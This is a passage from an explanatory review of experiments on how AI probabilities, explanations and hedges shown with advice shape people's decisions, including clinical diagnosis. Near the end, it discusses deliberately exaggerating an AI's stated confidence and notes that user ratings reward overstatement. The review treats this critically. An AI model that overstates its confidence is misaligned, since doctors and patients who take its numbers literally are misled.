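| Two drugs with probabilities and an explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% | 70% |

Showing students probabilities reduced the AI's influence on them, which helped when its advice was wrong but hurt when it was right. Explanations increased its influence, and adding one to the probabilities removed most of the protection against wrong advice.

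How the researchers measured accuracy probably explains part of the effect of the probabilities. A student who copied "70% and 30%" would give the correct drug 0.70 when the AI's first choice was right, even if the student would have prescribed it without hesitation. When the first choice was wrong but the second was right, copying would give the correct drug 0.30 instead of 0.

Wrong advice had most of its harmful effect even without an explanation. Students whose first choice was right gave the correct drug an average probability of 79.9% before they saw the advice. The average fell to 35.7% after wrong advice without an explanation and to 21.3% after wrong advice with one.

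Khanna and colleagues suggest showing explanations only when the AI's confidence is high, and estimate that this would be more useful than always showing them. They calculated this from existing results and did not test it on new participants. The approach would also fail when the AI is confidently wrong.

Correct explanations may not reliably help. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students in which misleading explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it.

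Expertise seems to offer some protection against wrong AI advice. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied AI help with diagnosing skin conditions. Explanations from a language model made lay people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Experienced primary care doctors benefited whether or not the AI was correct. When the AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, so a clinic using the skin-lesion model could ask doctors to record a diagnosis before seeing the model's prediction.

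This appears to conflict with a result from Khanna and colleagues, who found that wrong explanations did the most harm to students who were competent but appropriately unsure, lowering their accuracy by 12.4 points. But even the most competent participants in that study were students, and being good at exam questions may not protect people as well as years of seeing patients.

### More confidence, or more accuracy?

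An explanation can also make people feel surer without making them more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments. In the first, 27 students solved visual puzzles by completing a pattern of shapes. They answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation.

| | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
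|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The rise in confidence at the last step was statistically significant, but everyone who looked at the puzzles a third time also got an explanation, so some of the rise may have come from looking again. An earlier experiment, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), found no evidence that explanations raised confidence beyond the effect of the AI's answer. The type of explanation may also matter, since a fluent paragraph could be more persuasive than a chart.

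Cohen and colleagues then gave 100 other students similar puzzles, with 20 people in each of five conditions. The AI was right on six puzzles out of ten. Students working alone averaged 24.6%, while those given the AI's answer averaged between 53.5% and 60.5%, depending on what accompanied it. Students shown probabilities scored highest, but the differences between the four kinds of help were not significant.

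The students didn't use all the useful information in the probabilities. The researchers calculated that accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if a computer had accepted the AI's answer whenever the AI's top two probabilities were far apart and kept the student's answer otherwise. They calculated this afterwards from the same students' answers, so the rule might work less well with new people.

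The third experiment had a very different result. Eighty students answered ten LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six.

| Help | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

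The model's explanations improved both kinds of decision, as good explanations should, and were the only kind of help that took students above the AI's own 60%. A plausible reason is that readers can easily check a written argument about another written argument and find the faulty step, whereas they have to translate a paragraph about shapes back into a picture before they can check it.

This result contradicts Bansal and colleagues' finding that explanations did not help on LSAT questions. Experts wrote the explanations in that earlier study, and Cohen and colleagues reused them for the third row of the table, where they did much worse than the model's explanations. The new study had only 20 students per condition and ten questions, so it needs repeating. It was also a poor test of probabilities, because ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers.

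### Hedging in the right places

Language models can also express uncertainty with phrases such as "I'm not sure". *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied these hedges in recordings of a puzzle game. A person who could see the finished pattern told GPT-4.1 which pieces to place, but could not see what it did. The researchers showed the exchanges to 210 people in Britain and asked whether they would accept each placement. About 36% of the placements were right.

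| What participants saw | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The same, with hedges on some of the wrong placements | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The same, with hedges where the AI's entropy was high | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

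With the original messages, people could not tell right placements from wrong ones. Describing the piece helped, since participants could compare the description with the instruction. Adding hedges to wrong placements helped further, and people then caught errors about as well as those who could see the board. But the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put these hedges, which no real system can do.

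In the more realistic version in the fourth row, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 for a probability for each available piece and added a hedge when the entropy of these probabilities was above 1.34 nats. Of the hedged placements, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all placements, so the entropy was hardly better than chance at finding errors. Yet people accepted only 49% of the right placements that had a hedge, compared with 87% of the same placements without one.

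Participants judged recordings instead of playing the game, so they could not ask the AI which piece it meant. They responded to expressions of doubt, but their decisions clearly improved only when the AI expressed doubt where it was likely to be wrong. A clinic might mistake the first effect for the second. Without recruiting participants, a developer can check whether the doubt matches likely errors by measuring the AUROC of the uncertainty estimate. The AUROC of the model's entropy was only about 0.55.

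### Numbers, frequencies and words

Researchers have shown uncertainty to people in several formats, often without comparing them. Zhang and colleagues used frequencies ("8 times out of 10") because earlier work suggested that people understand these better than probabilities. Fregosi and colleagues used words because people disagree about what numbers mean. For example, one study had treated 75% as high confidence and another had treated it as medium. Neither team tested its format against the alternative.

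Describing risk in words may be enough when the decision is simple, but it can hide differences that matter. The clinic's threshold for referral is a 4.8% chance of melanoma. If a system described both 3% and 8% as "low risk", the doctor couldn't tell who needed a referral.

People's opinions of a format are a poor guide to how well it works. Cohen and colleagues' students rated probabilities as the clearest help on the visual puzzles, at 4.42 out of 5 compared with about 3.5 for explanations, but were not significantly more accurate with probabilities. In Fregosi and colleagues' study, people rated advice as more useful when it came with high confidence (2.48 out of 4) than with low confidence (1.87). Whether the confidence matched the answer affected their ratings much less (2.21 compared with 2.09). A developer who relied on user ratings would therefore have a reason to make a system overstate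 its confidence.

Some researchers have considered exaggerating an AI's confidence on purpose. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, who found that this can sometimes make people more accurate. This could happen if people tend to underweight good advice. But exaggeration would mislead a doctor who takes the numbers literally, for example by pushing a patient's reported chance of melanoma below the clinic's threshold.

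People also learn from experience how much to trust an AI. Poelitz and colleagues describe research by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI's observed accuracy had more effect than its stated confidence on whether people accepted its answers. Relying on observed accuracy can help users of a badly calibrated system if they find out when it was wrong. But a doctor may never learn the true diagnosis of a patient the clinic sent home, and so could come to trust a system that misses melanomas.

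### Uncertainty estimates or explanations?

Which kind of help looks better depends partly on how often the AI in the experiment is right. On Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, students who saw the language model's explanations accepted 84.2% of its right answers and corrected 16.2% of its wrong ones. With probabilities, the figures were 75.8% and 37.5%. The formula at the start of this section gives the accuracy for different values of a:

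| AI's accuracy | With explanations | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, as in the experiment | 57% | 60% |
| 72% | 65% | 65% |
| 90% | 77% | 72% |

Probabilities work better than explanations when the AI is weak, but worse when it is strong, even though people's behaviour is the same in every row. The last two rows are hypothetical. The differences in behaviour were not statistically significant, the two groups got advice from different AI models, and people might check a more accurate AI less carefully. But the calculation shows why results from an AI that is wrong 40% of the time may not apply to a clinic whose model is wrong 7% of the time.

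Accuracy also weights all mistakes equally, although the clinic considers a missed melanoma 20 times worse than an unneeded referral. If a doctor referred more patients like B because of an uncertainty estimate, accuracy could fall even though the extra referrals prevented serious harm. In an experiment that measured only accuracy, the estimate would then appear to have failed.

Most participants were crowd workers or students with no special knowledge of the task. The results therefore probably understate how much uncertainty estimates can help experts, who are more likely to have relevant knowledge that the model lacks. They may also overstate the harm from explanations, because the experienced doctors in Xu and colleagues' study resisted bad advice well.

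The evidence supports recalibrating a confidence score and then showing it to people, if it separates right answers from wrong ones. There is less support for adding explanations to improve decisions, because in most of these experiments explanations led people to accept right and wrong answers alike. The LSAT result suggests an exception for explanations that users can check. The experiments didn't test using explanations to contest a decision or to find a fault, such as a model's reliance on rulers, so they aren't evidence against those uses.

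The experiments also don't show that uncertainty estimates generally lead to better decisions than explanations. In Khanna and colleagues' study, explanations raised overall accuracy but probabilities did not. A clinic that wants to know which would help its own doctors could randomly assign them to see the model's diagnosis alone, with its probabilities, or with an explanation. The doctors should record their own decision before seeing the model's output. The clinic should then count missed melanomas and unneeded referrals separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong.
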